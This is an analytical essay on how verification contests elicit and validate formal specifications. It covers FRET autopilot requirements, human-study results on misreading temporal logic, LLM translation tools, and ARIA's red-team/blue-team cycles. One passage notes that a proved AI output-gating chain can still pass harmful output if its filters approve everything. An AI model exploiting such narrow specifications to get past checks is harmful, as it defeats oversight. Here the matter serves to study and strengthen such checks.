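if (bank > 30 and roll hold engaged), the autopilot shall immediately satisfy (reference = 30)

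In FRET, "if" is a trigger. It applies only at the step where the condition changes from false to true, which the team noticed when they tried the sentence in the simulator. They wanted the response at every step where the condition holds, so they made the rule permanent:

always (bank > 30 and roll hold engaged → reference = 30)

This still left open whether "engaged" meant the moment of switching on or the whole time the mode is on. The third version names the mode explicitly and applies only at its first step:

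always (roll hold has just begun → (bank > 30 → reference = 30))

Kind2 refuted this in under a second. In its counterexample, the aircraft is level at one step and banked by 90 degrees at the next, 0.025 seconds later, when roll hold begins. The reference is then 0 instead of 30. No aircraft rolls that fast, but the team had checked the roll autopilot separately from the aircraft's physics, so the angle could jump. The counterexample was still useful, because 0 was the bank at the previous step. The team looked into the model and found that it simply stores the last bank before the mode begins. They changed the requirement to match:

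always (roll hold has just begun → (bank > 30 → reference = bank at the previous step))

Kind2 proved it. Mavridou and colleagues nevertheless believed that the third version was right and the model was incomplete or wrong.

The versions differ most clearly in two situations. In the first, a pilot engages roll hold in a steady 50-degree bank. In the second, the pilot engages it at 20 degrees, and a gust later tips the aircraft to 35. The table assumes that "engaged" stays true while the mode is on.

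| Version | Engaged at 50° | Engaged at 20°, then a gust to 35° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reference 30° at the first step | reference 30° at the step where the bank passes 30° |
| 2 | reference 30° for as long as the bank exceeds 30° | the same |
| 3 | reference 30° at the first step | no requirement |
| 4 | reference 50° at the first step | no requirement |

The fourth version looks like a small correction to the timing, but it removes the 30-degree limit, which was the point of the requirement.

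### Fitting the requirement to the system

The last step did no harm in a study of tools, because it established exactly what the model does and the team's results still list AP-003c as refuted. The same step would be dangerous in a contest. If the organizers' reference autopilot failed the third version, they might conclude that the text was wrong and publish the fourth. A team whose autopilot limits the reference to 30 degrees, as the original sentence requires, would then fail, and could pass only by copying the fault in the organizers' autopilot. Because that autopilot comes with a proof, nobody would have much reason to check it again.

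The fault may be deliberate. Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues used a version of the same benchmark in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (2019). They report that its maker, which they call "company A", put faults into the models based on mistakes it had seen before, and asks tool vendors to find as many violated requirements as possible without telling them where the faults are. A vendor that edits the requirements until the models pass would be certifying models that still contain those faults.

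The NASA team did something similar with a more safety-critical requirement. It requires an autopilot to pull the aircraft up when sensor readings exceed their limits, provided the pilot is not in control and the system is working. In an earlier paper on the study, *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues first required the pull-up in the same step as the warning, then one step later. Kind2 refuted both versions. Simulation showed that the model reacts to a warning only if there was none in the three steps before it. The team weakened the requirement to match this behavior, and Kind2 proved that the model satisfies it. The requirement now allows an autopilot to ignore the second of two warnings in quick succession. The engineers may have wanted this, but neither the simulation nor the proof can show whether they did.

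Organizers can't ban all changes, because expert requirements contain mistakes. They can ask the expert about a concrete situation without revealing what the reference controller does: "The aircraft is banked at 50 degrees when the pilot engages roll hold. What bank angle should the autopilot hold?" The expert can answer without reading any logic, and the answer rules out the fourth version.

### Two clauses that no autopilot can meet

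The same autopilot can be in one of several states, including "transition", "standby" and "nominal". Two of its requirements, FSM-002 and FSM-003, become

always (state = transition and pilot in control → new state = standby)

always (state = transition and system supported and sensor data good → new state = nominal)

Each clause is sensible by itself, but if the pilot takes control while the system is supported and the data is good, together they require the autopilot to enter two states at once. Kind2 proved the first clause and refuted the second with a counterexample in which all these conditions held. After the team added "and pilot not in control" to the second clause, Kind2 proved it too.

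This repair also fits the text to the model, but here some change was unavoidable because no autopilot could have satisfied both clauses. Adding "and not (system supported and sensor data good)" to the first clause would also have removed the contradiction, but it would have kept a pilot from taking over during a transition whenever everything was working. Software can find the conflict, but someone who knows flying should choose the repair, because that choice determines who flies the aircraft.

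Organizers no longer need a model to find such conflicts. In *Let's speak FRETish*, Mavridou describes a realizability check that is now part of FRET. It groups requirements that share variables and checks each group separately, which keeps the computation manageable.

### The expert, the translator and the language

Errors entered the Lockheed Martin requirements at three points, and each needs a different remedy.

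The engineers who wrote the requirements made some of the mistakes. Besides the contradiction, two requirements were so unclear that the team could not interpret them even with the control engineer's help, one was trivial, and one was outside the scope of the model. Only the original writers can clarify the two unclear requirements, so a contest should keep its experts available after they submit their list.

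The translators made others, such as the first two versions of AP-003c. According to Mavridou and colleagues, Nejati's team translated the same requirement as

always (bank > 30 → reference = 30)

This omits the moment of engagement, as Mavridou and colleagues point out. It also covers only one direction, because a bank to the other side has a negative value. Another requirement limits how far the aircraft may overshoot a commanded bank "in calm air". Bourbouh (2019), in slides also titled *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, lists it among the requirements for which the team needed a domain expert. The formal version in the earlier paper doesn't mention calm air, so read literally it also applies in turbulent air.

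Two independent translations are a good defence against such mistakes. Software can search for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other, and the expert can say which result is right. For example, if roll hold begins at a bank of −50 degrees, one team's version of AP-003c requires a reference of −30 degrees and the other team's requires nothing.

The remaining errors come from FRET's language. It could not express a condition that has to persist for some time, so the team left out a requirement that the signal integrator reach 10 after integrating a constant 1 for ten seconds. It also could not refer to a variable's previous value, so the team defined that value in the code beneath the FRET sentence, where a domain expert is unlikely to look. A requirement about the product of two rotation matrices became nine separate sentences. Bourbouh also lists a minimum roll bandwidth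 as impossible to formalize. Bandwidth describes how quickly commands can alternate before the aircraft stops following them, so checking it requires comparing many runs, whereas a temporal logic formula normally applies to one run at a time.

A contest that accepts only requirements that its specification language can express would drop such requirements without anyone deciding that they don't matter. The organizers should at least publish them in English and test them in simulation.

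### What it costs to ask

Later studies have used FRET for robots and other autonomous systems, including a tilt-rotor drone in Sheridan, Becker and colleagues, *Sharper Specs for Smarter Drones*. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, give the clearest account of the effort involved. They formalized 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. Clarifying unclear requirements took about ten hours of discussion with a domain expert over ten weeks, or roughly four minutes per requirement. That figure probably excludes the time the expert spent reviewing all the requirements beforehand and checking every formal version afterwards. Two researchers translated the requirements, and a FRET specialist also checked the translations.

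Much of the discussion was about turning words into numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The numbers came from the expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments. With the 0.9 threshold, a robot can fail to detect one in ten potential collisions with the user and still meet the accuracy requirement, which the original wording did not imply. An expert who agrees to "0.9" may not agree to that, so the translator should describe the requirement to the expert in those terms.

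The 146 requirements became 117 different formulas, mainly because separate hazards often led to the same rule. Merging requirements can also lose part of their meaning. One requirement is that the robot listen for the user's voice while it plays audio, and another is that it stop the audio when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which applies once the robot detects speech. A robot with its microphone switched off never detects speech, so it satisfies the formula vacuously.

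The realizability check found a conflict between requirements about confirming spoken commands. It also found that four of six categories were missing assumptions about the robot's starting state. But the check ignores probabilities, and it crashed or ran out of time on some groups of requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues propose new wording to resolve the conflict but do not report whether it worked.

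Consulting experts can also add requirements. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) started with 14 requirements that an industrial partner had supplied for an aircraft engine controller. After talking with the partner's engineers and examining 20 test cases, they had 42. For a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, they turned requirements into monitors and ran them in simulation and on a physical test bed. The monitors exposed bugs in the requirements, which the team corrected.

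A VerifyThis task in 2022 used part of that robot's software, which shrinks a cloud of measured points while keeping its shape. Three teams shared the top score of two out of five, mostly for proving that the program uses memory safely and terminates. No team proved that the smaller cloud was a correct version of the original. Even a carefully elicited clause has little effect in a contest if teams can score by proving easier ones.

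Learned systems have made probabilities more important. Mavridou's team analysed 770 requirements from missions and industry and derived 13 templates for machine learning components. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) adds a probability field to FRET and translates the result into a probabilistic logic. Users can then express a clause such as "avoid obstacles with more than 99% probability over the mission", but someone still has to decide that 99% is enough.

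Language models can now do much of the translation from requirements to formulas. This makes the experts' time more valuable, because a model can produce a hundred plausible formulas in the time it takes an expert to answer one question. Newcomb and Ochoa note that judging whether a formula has the intended meaning takes expertise in logic, which most domain experts lack.

### Why experts may be worth the trouble

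Domain experts can find missing clauses that automatic checks on a specification can't, especially if someone questions the experts systematically. The dressing robot's requirements came from an analysis of what could go wrong at each stage of the task. For the robot's own behaviour, the analysts asked what would happen if each function failed to occur, occurred when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or had the wrong value. Organizers who only write down what seems important would probably not think of a user moving into the robot's path when a sleeve is half on.

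Experts also notice absurd values, and a pilot would have questioned ARCH-COMP's climb rate of 1,500 feet per second. Experts from outside the contest have no controller entered in it, so unlike the teams they gain nothing from a weak clause. This no longer holds if they work for a contestant, or if their own system is the reference and they would rather not see it fail. Operators of energy or transport systems could easily be in that position.

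Perhaps the best argument for eliciting requirements from experts is that it leaves an English sentence to check the formula against. When the NASA team's fourth version of AP-003c dropped the 30-degree limit, the loss was visible because the limit was still in the engineers' sentence. If the organizers had written only a formula and later adjusted it, no one would have had anything to compare it with. A contest should therefore publish the expert's original words next to each clause, along with every later version and the reason for the change. Teams can then report any mismatch, and the organizers can ask the expert what they meant.

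## Can people tell whether a formal specification is right? The signal temporal logic experiment

With elicitation, the expert eventually has to approve the formal text. FRET's plain-language explanations and simulator make a formula easier to understand, but that only helps if people who understand the formula also notice when it permits something dangerous. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people notice, using signal temporal logic specifications for a robot that plays capture the flag.

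### Thirty specifications each

Most of the 62 participants came from a volunteer pool that includes the general public. The team also emailed formal methods research groups to recruit experts. Everyone learned the rules and the notation, practised with feedback, and then judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60.

In the game, the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home across a grid while avoiding any red players, who never move. Each specification limited the plans that blue could follow. For each one, participants chose between three answers:

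- *Valid*: every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- *Invalid, no plan*: nothing blue could do satisfies the specification.
- *Invalid, blue can lose*: at least one plan satisfies the specification and still loses.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, which is short for a robot specification. Participants earned 5 dollars plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the participant with the best score won another 25 dollars.

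On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 15, more than the participants did.

Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification significantly affected accuracy. Participants preferred the English text, but they were no better at judging it. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (rank correlation with the score was 0.28). The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

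### Approving a specification that can lose

Participants tended to approve. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, and wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose. A made-up specification shows how this can happen:

within 30 steps (at the flag) and within 30 steps (at home)

Blue starts at home, so the second part of the specification is already true at the first step. A robot that walks to the flag and stays there therefore satisfies the specification but loses. Someone who checks the specification by imagining a good plan will think of walking to the flag and back, which satisfies both parts and wins. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they had found one winning plan.

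This error is a failure to see a loophole. The robot is meant to win, but it can satisfy the specification without winning. Contest organizers most need a human to catch this kind of error. A realizability check would catch a specification that no plan satisfies, but someone must define losing, as the rules of this game do, before software can search for a losing plan that satisfies the specification.

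### How far the result carries

Siu and colleagues do not claim that their 45% predicts how well people would check real robots. The participants had only just learned the game, whereas a brake engineer with years of experience would probably notice a wrong braking limit. But real specifications are usually longer than these, and real intentions are vaguer than "win the game".

The experiment had only 13 trained participants, so it provides little evidence about the best experts. Siu and colleagues cite older studies of Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. They also point out that formal methods courses rarely teach people to check specifications by hand. Auditors and lawyers, who look for ways around rules, may be better at checking them than logicians.

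The payments also matter, because participants lost only 67 cents by approving a dangerous specification and at most that much by rejecting a good one. A contest could instead pay reviewers for every losing plan they find.

Claims that people can easily read temporal logic had even less support. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but the authors.

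### Asking people to draw the robot's path

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) describes a second experiment by the same laboratory, which tried the obvious remedy of making people work through examples. Participants had to draw three paths that satisfied a specification and won before calling it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. One group got no feedback on its drawings, another used software that rejected any path that violated the specification, and a control group drew nothing.

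| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant. There were two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50%. The overall accuracy of 65% is about as far above chance as the 45% in the first experiment. These figures leave out eight of the 55 participants, who had given up on the task, and four who took part while thinking aloud.

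The drawings help explain why the extra work achieved so little. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved a specification had often drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the specification well enough to follow it, but they drew winning paths and missed the losing ones it also allowed. One participant did the opposite and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a good way to look for loopholes.

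People in this experiment were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications, so the size of the approval bias is uncertain. The experiment also lasted only one session, and longer training might help. The specifications deliberately used map coordinates, because a clause such as "always (distance from the red player > 2)" would have made the task trivial. That is encouraging for contest organizers, who can write clauses using the distances and speeds that experts care about.

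### Common misreadings

Some mistakes come from the logic itself. In the survey rounds of *Little Tricky Logic* that scored translations, Greenman and colleagues found errors in 15 to 24% of answers when people translated formulas into English, and in 28 to 47% when they translated English into formulas. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". If someone means "always (gap > 0)" but writes only "gap > 0", the clause covers only the first moment of the drive, so any car that starts with a gap satisfies it. Readers also tended to add an "always" that wasn't there, so a reviewer may make the same mistake as the writer and approve the clause.

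A later set of surveys, which Greenman, Prasad and colleagues report in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, compares three tasks. The percentages are wrong answers:

| Task | Students taught temporal logic | Researchers | Beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a given run satisfies a formula | 2–3% | 8% | 20–27% |
| Describe a formula in English | 16% | 20% | 39–48% |
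| Write a formula from English | 21–25% | 34% | 63–66% |

The groups answered partly different questions, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Judging a run also takes only a yes or no, so the right answer is easier to guess. Even so, every group found judging runs the easiest task, which suggests showing experts runs instead of formulas.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues built an automated tutor to target these misreadings, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (2025). But knowing the operators better is unlikely to be enough, because in Siu and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the specifications in English did no better than those who saw them in symbols.

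### Language models as translators

A language model that writes formulas for an expert can also explain them. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) have a model translate a requirement into signal temporal logic and then restate the formula in English. The user accepts the restatement or corrects it in ordinary words, for up to ten rounds. In one example, a user wants a blind to "remain closed for the next 5 minutes", but the first formula requires the blind to be closed only at some moment in those five minutes. The restatement makes the error obvious, and the next formula is right.

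On 500 requirements written by experts, an automated judge accepted 81 to 89% of the four strongest models' formulas at the first attempt and 98 to 99% after corrections. The same software also played the user. Human experts then checked 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629.

Real users took part in 280 sessions and accepted a formula in 72% of them. With the four strongest models, they accepted one in 93 to 100% of sessions. An approval bias would inflate these rates, but users accepted only 3 of 40 formulas from the weakest model, so they weren't approving everything. Their task was also easier than the one in the capture-the-flag experiment, because they could compare the restatement with their own sentence instead of working out every behaviour the formula permits.

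Other studies define a correct translation differently:

- *Same meaning as a reference formula.* *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses a program to check that the two formulas accept the same runs. Newcomb and Ochoa also used reference formulas, which they wrote by hand.
- *A language model's verdict.* *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) counts exact matches and sends everything else to a model that judges whether the meaning is the same.
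- *Human ratings.* In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people rated specifications that language models had written in structured English from food-safety law. They called 94% mostly or fully complete.

None of these measures is good at detecting a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the reference formula lacks a clause, a translation that lacks it too counts as correct. Restating the formula doesn't help either, because the user's sentence, the formula and the restatement all omit the same requirement.

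Ratings could in principle reveal such a gap, but experts can miss it too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a program meant to return the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled its specification "strong", but it required only that every returned element be in both lists, with no duplicates, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. An automated test found the gap by changing correct outputs into wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

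### Showing experts what a specification permits

Experts can also judge behaviour without seeing any formula. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs from a programmer's request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. The programmer then says whether an output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. They were judging code rather than specifications, but the improvement is much larger than the one from drawing paths. One likely reason is that the software chose the examples, so the developers didn't have to think of the awkward cases themselves.

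Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, apply the same idea to temporal logic. Their program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. It picks two formulas and shows the user a run that only one of them accepts. The user says whether the run is acceptable, and the program removes every formula that conflicts with the answer.

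In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user explains that a delivery should follow each pickup, but doesn't mention that there should be no second pickup before the delivery. This missing requirement emerges when the program shows a run with two pickups and then a delivery, and the user rejects it.

The program found the right formula in all 36 test cases when it compared every candidate. It needed about six questions on average after ten initial examples, or between two and three when it showed only runs that were possible in the robot's surroundings. But the user in these tests was simulated and never made a mistake. A real expert who wrongly approves one run would permanently remove the correct formula from the list. Organizers could repeat some questions later in a different form to catch such mistakes.

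The choice of examples matters a great deal. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) explain that acceptable examples expose specifications that are too strict, while unacceptable ones expose those that are too lax. They had GPT-5 write both kinds for requirements such as "only students can be enrolled in courses". Their own students' most common mistake was to write "no professor is enrolled". That version passes a test with an enrolled student and a test with an enrolled professor who isn't a student. A third example, in which the enrolled person is neither a student nor a professor, would have exposed the mistake. GPT-5's tests caught many wrong specifications, but these requirements did not involve time.

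### Do behaviours reveal omissions?

Experts would probably notice an omission more easily by looking at behaviours that a specification permits than by reading the specification, provided that software chooses the behaviours. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compares the two methods on an incomplete specification. But an omission leaves nothing in the text to notice, while its consequences can be easy to see. A driver who had read and approved the rules in the ABZ case study would still object immediately on seeing the car slow to a standstill with no traffic in sight.

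Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people runs that only just satisfy the specification. This is a good way to find misplaced limits, such as a safe distance that is five metres too short. It is less likely to reveal a missing clause, because a missing clause has no limit for a run to come close to. For example, a car that brakes at random on an empty road may be far from violating any clause in the specification. Organizers should therefore also show experts runs that differ as much as possible from each other and from normal driving. They could produce such runs by training controllers to satisfy the draft specification while behaving as strangely as possible.

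Simulated runs can only reveal omissions that the simulator can display. Roy and Huang's robot has two events, pickup and delivery, so no run could show it bumping into a person. Questions could help find such omissions. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), a language model identifies choices that a written description leaves open and generates questions about them before anyone writes a formula. A model could similarly generate a question for an expert, such as "Can anyone walk into the robot's path?"

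Organizers can also measure how easily their experts approve behaviours that a specification should forbid. They could delete a clause from a specification that the experts already agree on, generate behaviours that only the shortened version permits, and mix these with ordinary runs. An expert who accepts many of the forbidden behaviours shouldn't be the only person to approve the final text.

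## From elicited to team-declared specifications: ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British funder behind Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI plan, funded teams to elicit specifications from people who run physical systems such as power grids. In 2026 it began funding teams to declare their own specifications for security software, which independent attackers then try to break.

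### Pairing developers with operators

In an August 2024 call for proposals, ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot projects that would run until March 2026. It wanted product developers who would build AI tools for a particular sector, and organizations that might use such tools and would supply information, data and feedback. The developers would find out what these organizations needed, then draft mathematical models and safety specifications by hand or look for existing ones, because the programme's own AI tools weren't ready.

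Each team was supposed to turn this material into a "curriculum", a series of test problems from simple to complex. A power-grid team might start with three generators and work up to three hundred. The specifications would serve as benchmarks for the whole programme, and ARIA promised to tailor its AI systems to these problems. If a pilot team failed to elicit a requirement, the benchmark would omit it too, and nobody would notice if the AI systems ignored it. In a second phase, two to four teams would share about £8 million to build working products.

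ARIA looked for fields where experts broadly agree on how the system behaves, where small measurement errors don't ruin the predictions, and where somebody already controls the system in some way. These conditions make specifications easier to write, so the pilots could not show how elicitation works where the science is unsettled. ARIA left verified software out of the call because it thought the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, but verified software became the programme's main application less than two years later.

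### What the pilots produced

Nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Oxford led two of the projects, SAGEflex on the power grid and another on business processes. Both teams planned to produce safety specifications and test problems.

ARIA's programme page describes a third project, SAILS, in more detail. The start-up HASH leads the project, which deals with medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

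The page doesn't mention a finished safety specification. One may well exist, since the call let participants mark "specification information" as confidential and treated the models as the teams' property. But outsiders can't compare what the interviewees said with the formal text. Such a comparison revealed the missing 30-degree limit in the Lockheed Martin autopilot.

Eighty interviews are a lot more than the ten hours of discussion behind the dressing robot's requirements, and a supply chain probably needs them. Suppose everyone agrees on the clause

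always (stock of the drug > 0)

A wholesaler may read a clause about stock as referring to its warehouse, while a hospital pharmacist reads it as referring to the ward. Both would approve the clause, and neither would have made a mistake. But if the formula counts warehouse stock, a controller can satisfy it while patients go without.

### Why ARIA changed course

In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped choosing a team to develop specialized machine learning for the programme. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this team into tools for modelling and proof.

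ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the applications work too and turned to cybersecurity, but it allowed the pilots to run to their planned end. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI, behind a gatekeeper, before companies made risky models openly available. ARIA now considers that hope mistaken. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure.

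None of these reasons concerns the quality of the elicited specifications, so the cancellation isn't evidence against elicitation. But it removed the most interesting test of it. In the second phase, teams would have built controllers and decision tools for real operators, who could then have judged whether these matched what they had meant in the interviews.

### What proofs leave to trust

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in a revised programme thesis of May 2026. She writes that as AI systems find proofs faster, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is everything that has to be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof doesn't establish. It includes the specification, but not the AI system that found the proof.

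*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), an open letter about the cybersecurity call, cites a 2025 benchmark of more than twelve thousand tasks. Off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Newer models would presumably do better, but every task came with its specification, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model can write the right one.

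The thesis therefore includes work on elicitation tools and auditing tools. Elicitation tools should help stakeholders explain their requirements even when the knowledge is "tacit, partial, or held across multiple parties", as it is in the drug supply chain. Auditing tools should show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. That fits the evidence that people judge behaviours better than they judge formulas, but so far these are capabilities Ammann wants to see developed.

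### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Some clauses contain a number that no expert can supply from technical knowledge alone. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. For a power grid, such a clause could read

P(blackout this year with the controller) − P(blackout this year if it does nothing) ≤ ε

where ε is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. A grid engineer may be able to estimate the two probabilities but has no special right to choose ε for the households that would lose power. Ammann wants processes in which diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications. She also wants "quantitative bargaining solutions", which are rules for calculating a compromise from the groups' stated preferences, even when those preferences are only partly known. An earlier ARIA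 call sought researchers from economics, law and political science for this kind of work.

Deliberation could easily focus on the wrong part of the formula. Suppose a citizens' panel settles on an ε of 1 in 10,000. For one regional grid, that allows one extra blackout in 10,000 years. If a thousand local grids install the controller, it allows one every ten years somewhere in the country. The panel might have chosen a different ε if it had seen the national figure.

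The meaning of "does nothing" matters even more. If it means that nobody balances supply and demand, the grid soon fails, so the second probability is close to 1 and the clause holds for any controller, even one that causes a blackout every week. If it means that the present operators stay in charge, the clause is hard to satisfy. Under the 2024 call, participating operators were supposed to help establish a baseline from current operations, which was a sensible solution.

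So a panel needs to discuss the baseline and the definition of harm along with ε, preferably using concrete cases. In a contest, the panel should finish before the teams start work. Teams shouldn't choose ε themselves, since a larger value makes every proof easier.

### Six weeks to prove, one week to attack

In its cybersecurity call of 20 May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security software and prove that it has certain properties. One independent "red team", which could not include any blue team organization, would get £2–3 million to attack all of the software.

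Work proceeds in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, a blue team builds a component and proves it correct against a specification and a threat model that the team has declared. The threat model states what an attacker can do.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break the component. It writes a report on every attempt, with the material needed to reproduce any successful break.
3. For one week, the blue team studies the report and picks its next target, which ARIA has to approve.

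The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout the first six weeks, so it can look for missing clauses while the specification is still a draft. The judges at VerifyThis have much less time, and in the ABZ case study nobody had the job of breaking the entries.

ARIA also guards against teams weakening their own specifications. It judges how precise and complete the specification is, how realistic the threat model is and how clear the remaining assumptions are, as well as performance under attack. It won't fund projects whose claims are vague or inflated. The teams write the specifications, but infrastructure operators advise on them, so the new design keeps some elicitation.

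All specifications and proofs must be public, whereas the 2024 participants could keep theirs confidential. Teams still own their software. Publication helps real attackers, who can read exactly what a component doesn't guarantee, but it also gives outsiders a chance to find gaps in the specification first.

ARIA has since announced eight projects with £22 million in funding, more than it had planned. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A second round of applications closed on 31 October 2026, and ARIA was due to notify applicants on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The first projects were supposed to start on 1 September, so their first cycle would have ended in late October. ARIA's programme page doesn't yet report any results from that cycle.

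### What counts as a break

One of the example targets in the call, a control plane for WireGuard, shows what a red team could add. WireGuard is a widely used protocol for encrypted connections between devices, and the control plane is a separate program that determines which devices may connect to each other. In ARIA's sketch of a specification, the control plane must compute settings that let only authorized devices reach the network's resources, including after an administrator removes a device.

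Suppose a thief steals a laptop and the administrator removes it while a file server is cut off from the control plane. The control plane correctly computes new settings without the laptop. The server still has the old ones, so it lets the laptop in. If the team's specification covers only the settings that the control plane computes, the proof is flawless and the thief can read the files. ARIA lists stale access among the attacks that this component should withstand, so the red team could report a break. The blue team could then add something like

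always (no contact with the control plane for 10 minutes → accept no connections)

Other attacks would lead to disputes. Another of ARIA's examples is a system that sends every output of an AI model through a chain of checks before it reaches the outside world. The proof has to show that no output can bypass the chain, but not that the checks are any good, so a system whose filters approve everything meets the specification. ARIA acknowledges this limit. If a red team gets a harmful message past a bad filter, the blue team can fairly reply that its claim is still true.

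A contest would need separate verdicts for these cases, because otherwise teams would spend the review week arguing about scope. If an attack contradicts the proved claim, something in the trust base is wrong, and the entry should lose credit for the proof until the team has found the fault. If the claim is true but too narrow, the proof is still valid, but the specification should lose points.

The fault can also lie in the proof checker. ARIA expects AI-driven proof search to find the corner cases in which a checker accepts an invalid proof, and it lists a verified checker as a possible target. In a controller contest, every entry may depend on the same checker, so organizers should have it adversarially tested before scoring entries.

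### A week without a break

A successful attack shows that a clause is missing or an assumption is false, but an unsuccessful one is much harder to interpret. Suppose half of all declared specifications lack an important clause, and the red team finds 30% of these gaps within a week. Out of 100 systems, 50 have a gap, and the red team finds 15 of them. That leaves 85 systems in which the red team found no gap, but 35 of these, or 41%, still have one. If the red team finds 80% of the gaps, the figure drops to 17%.

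Nobody knows the real detection rate. Organizers could estimate it by deliberately deleting clauses, as when testing expert reviewers, but the gaps they create may be easier to find than gaps nobody has thought of.

Money also limits the search. ARIA expected the red team to deal with three to five blue teams at once. If all eight projects run together for seven cycles and the red team's budget is £2.5 million, each attack gets about £45,000, including the time spent watching the blue team build. A blue team can spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing alone. ARIA may have raised the red team's budget since the call, and probably should have.

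The red team's contract ties payment to its deliverables in each cycle. This avoids rewarding attackers for exaggerating trivial faults, but they also earn little extra by searching for one more day. A contest could add a bonus for each missing clause that the judges confirm.

### The helicopter precedent

ARIA's precedent is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built formally verified software for vehicles, including the flight control of a manned helicopter, and expert red teams could not break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

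HACMS is good evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers on a real vehicle, but it doesn't show that such methods scale. One of the components that held up in HACMS was seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Ammann's letter, verifying its 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years. At that pace, a blue team of four would verify about 160 lines in its six weeks, which is why ARIA insists that AI do much of the work.

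HACMS also provides less support for a controller contest than its helicopter demonstration suggests. The attackers were looking for exploitable bugs, but a helicopter that is impossible to hack can still fly into a hillside if its specification doesn't cover terrain.

### Attacking a physical controller

ARIA's case for cybersecurity depends on defining the problem narrowly, as attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. This definition excludes phishing, misconfigured systems and hardware tampering. Engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker might send this way, but no such description exists for the conditions a car may face, which include ice, worn brakes or a mattress on the motorway.

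It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a controller has succeeded. Someone who gains control of a server without a password has plainly broken it, but when a red team causes a simulated car to crash, the crash may have been unavoidable for any controller, or the simulator may be wrong. A controller contest therefore needs a proven condition for when a crash is avoidable, like the one Prebet and colleagues had, before the attacks begin.

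In other respects a simulated controller is easier to attack, since attackers can crash it thousands of times without risk. A week also gives them time to run many searches like the one Prebet and colleagues ran for forbidden actions. But such searches only find violations of conditions that somebody has already written down.

A red team for physical controllers should include people who know the domain, such as test drivers or grid operators, to find clauses missing from the specification. They would look for bad behaviour that the specification permits. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiments often failed to find such behaviour.

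A contest that used these cycles should keep the same plant for several of them, and add each missing clause found in one cycle to the specification every team must meet in the next. ARIA's blue teams can instead move to a new target every eight weeks, which suits an agency that wants to find out how much AI can now verify.

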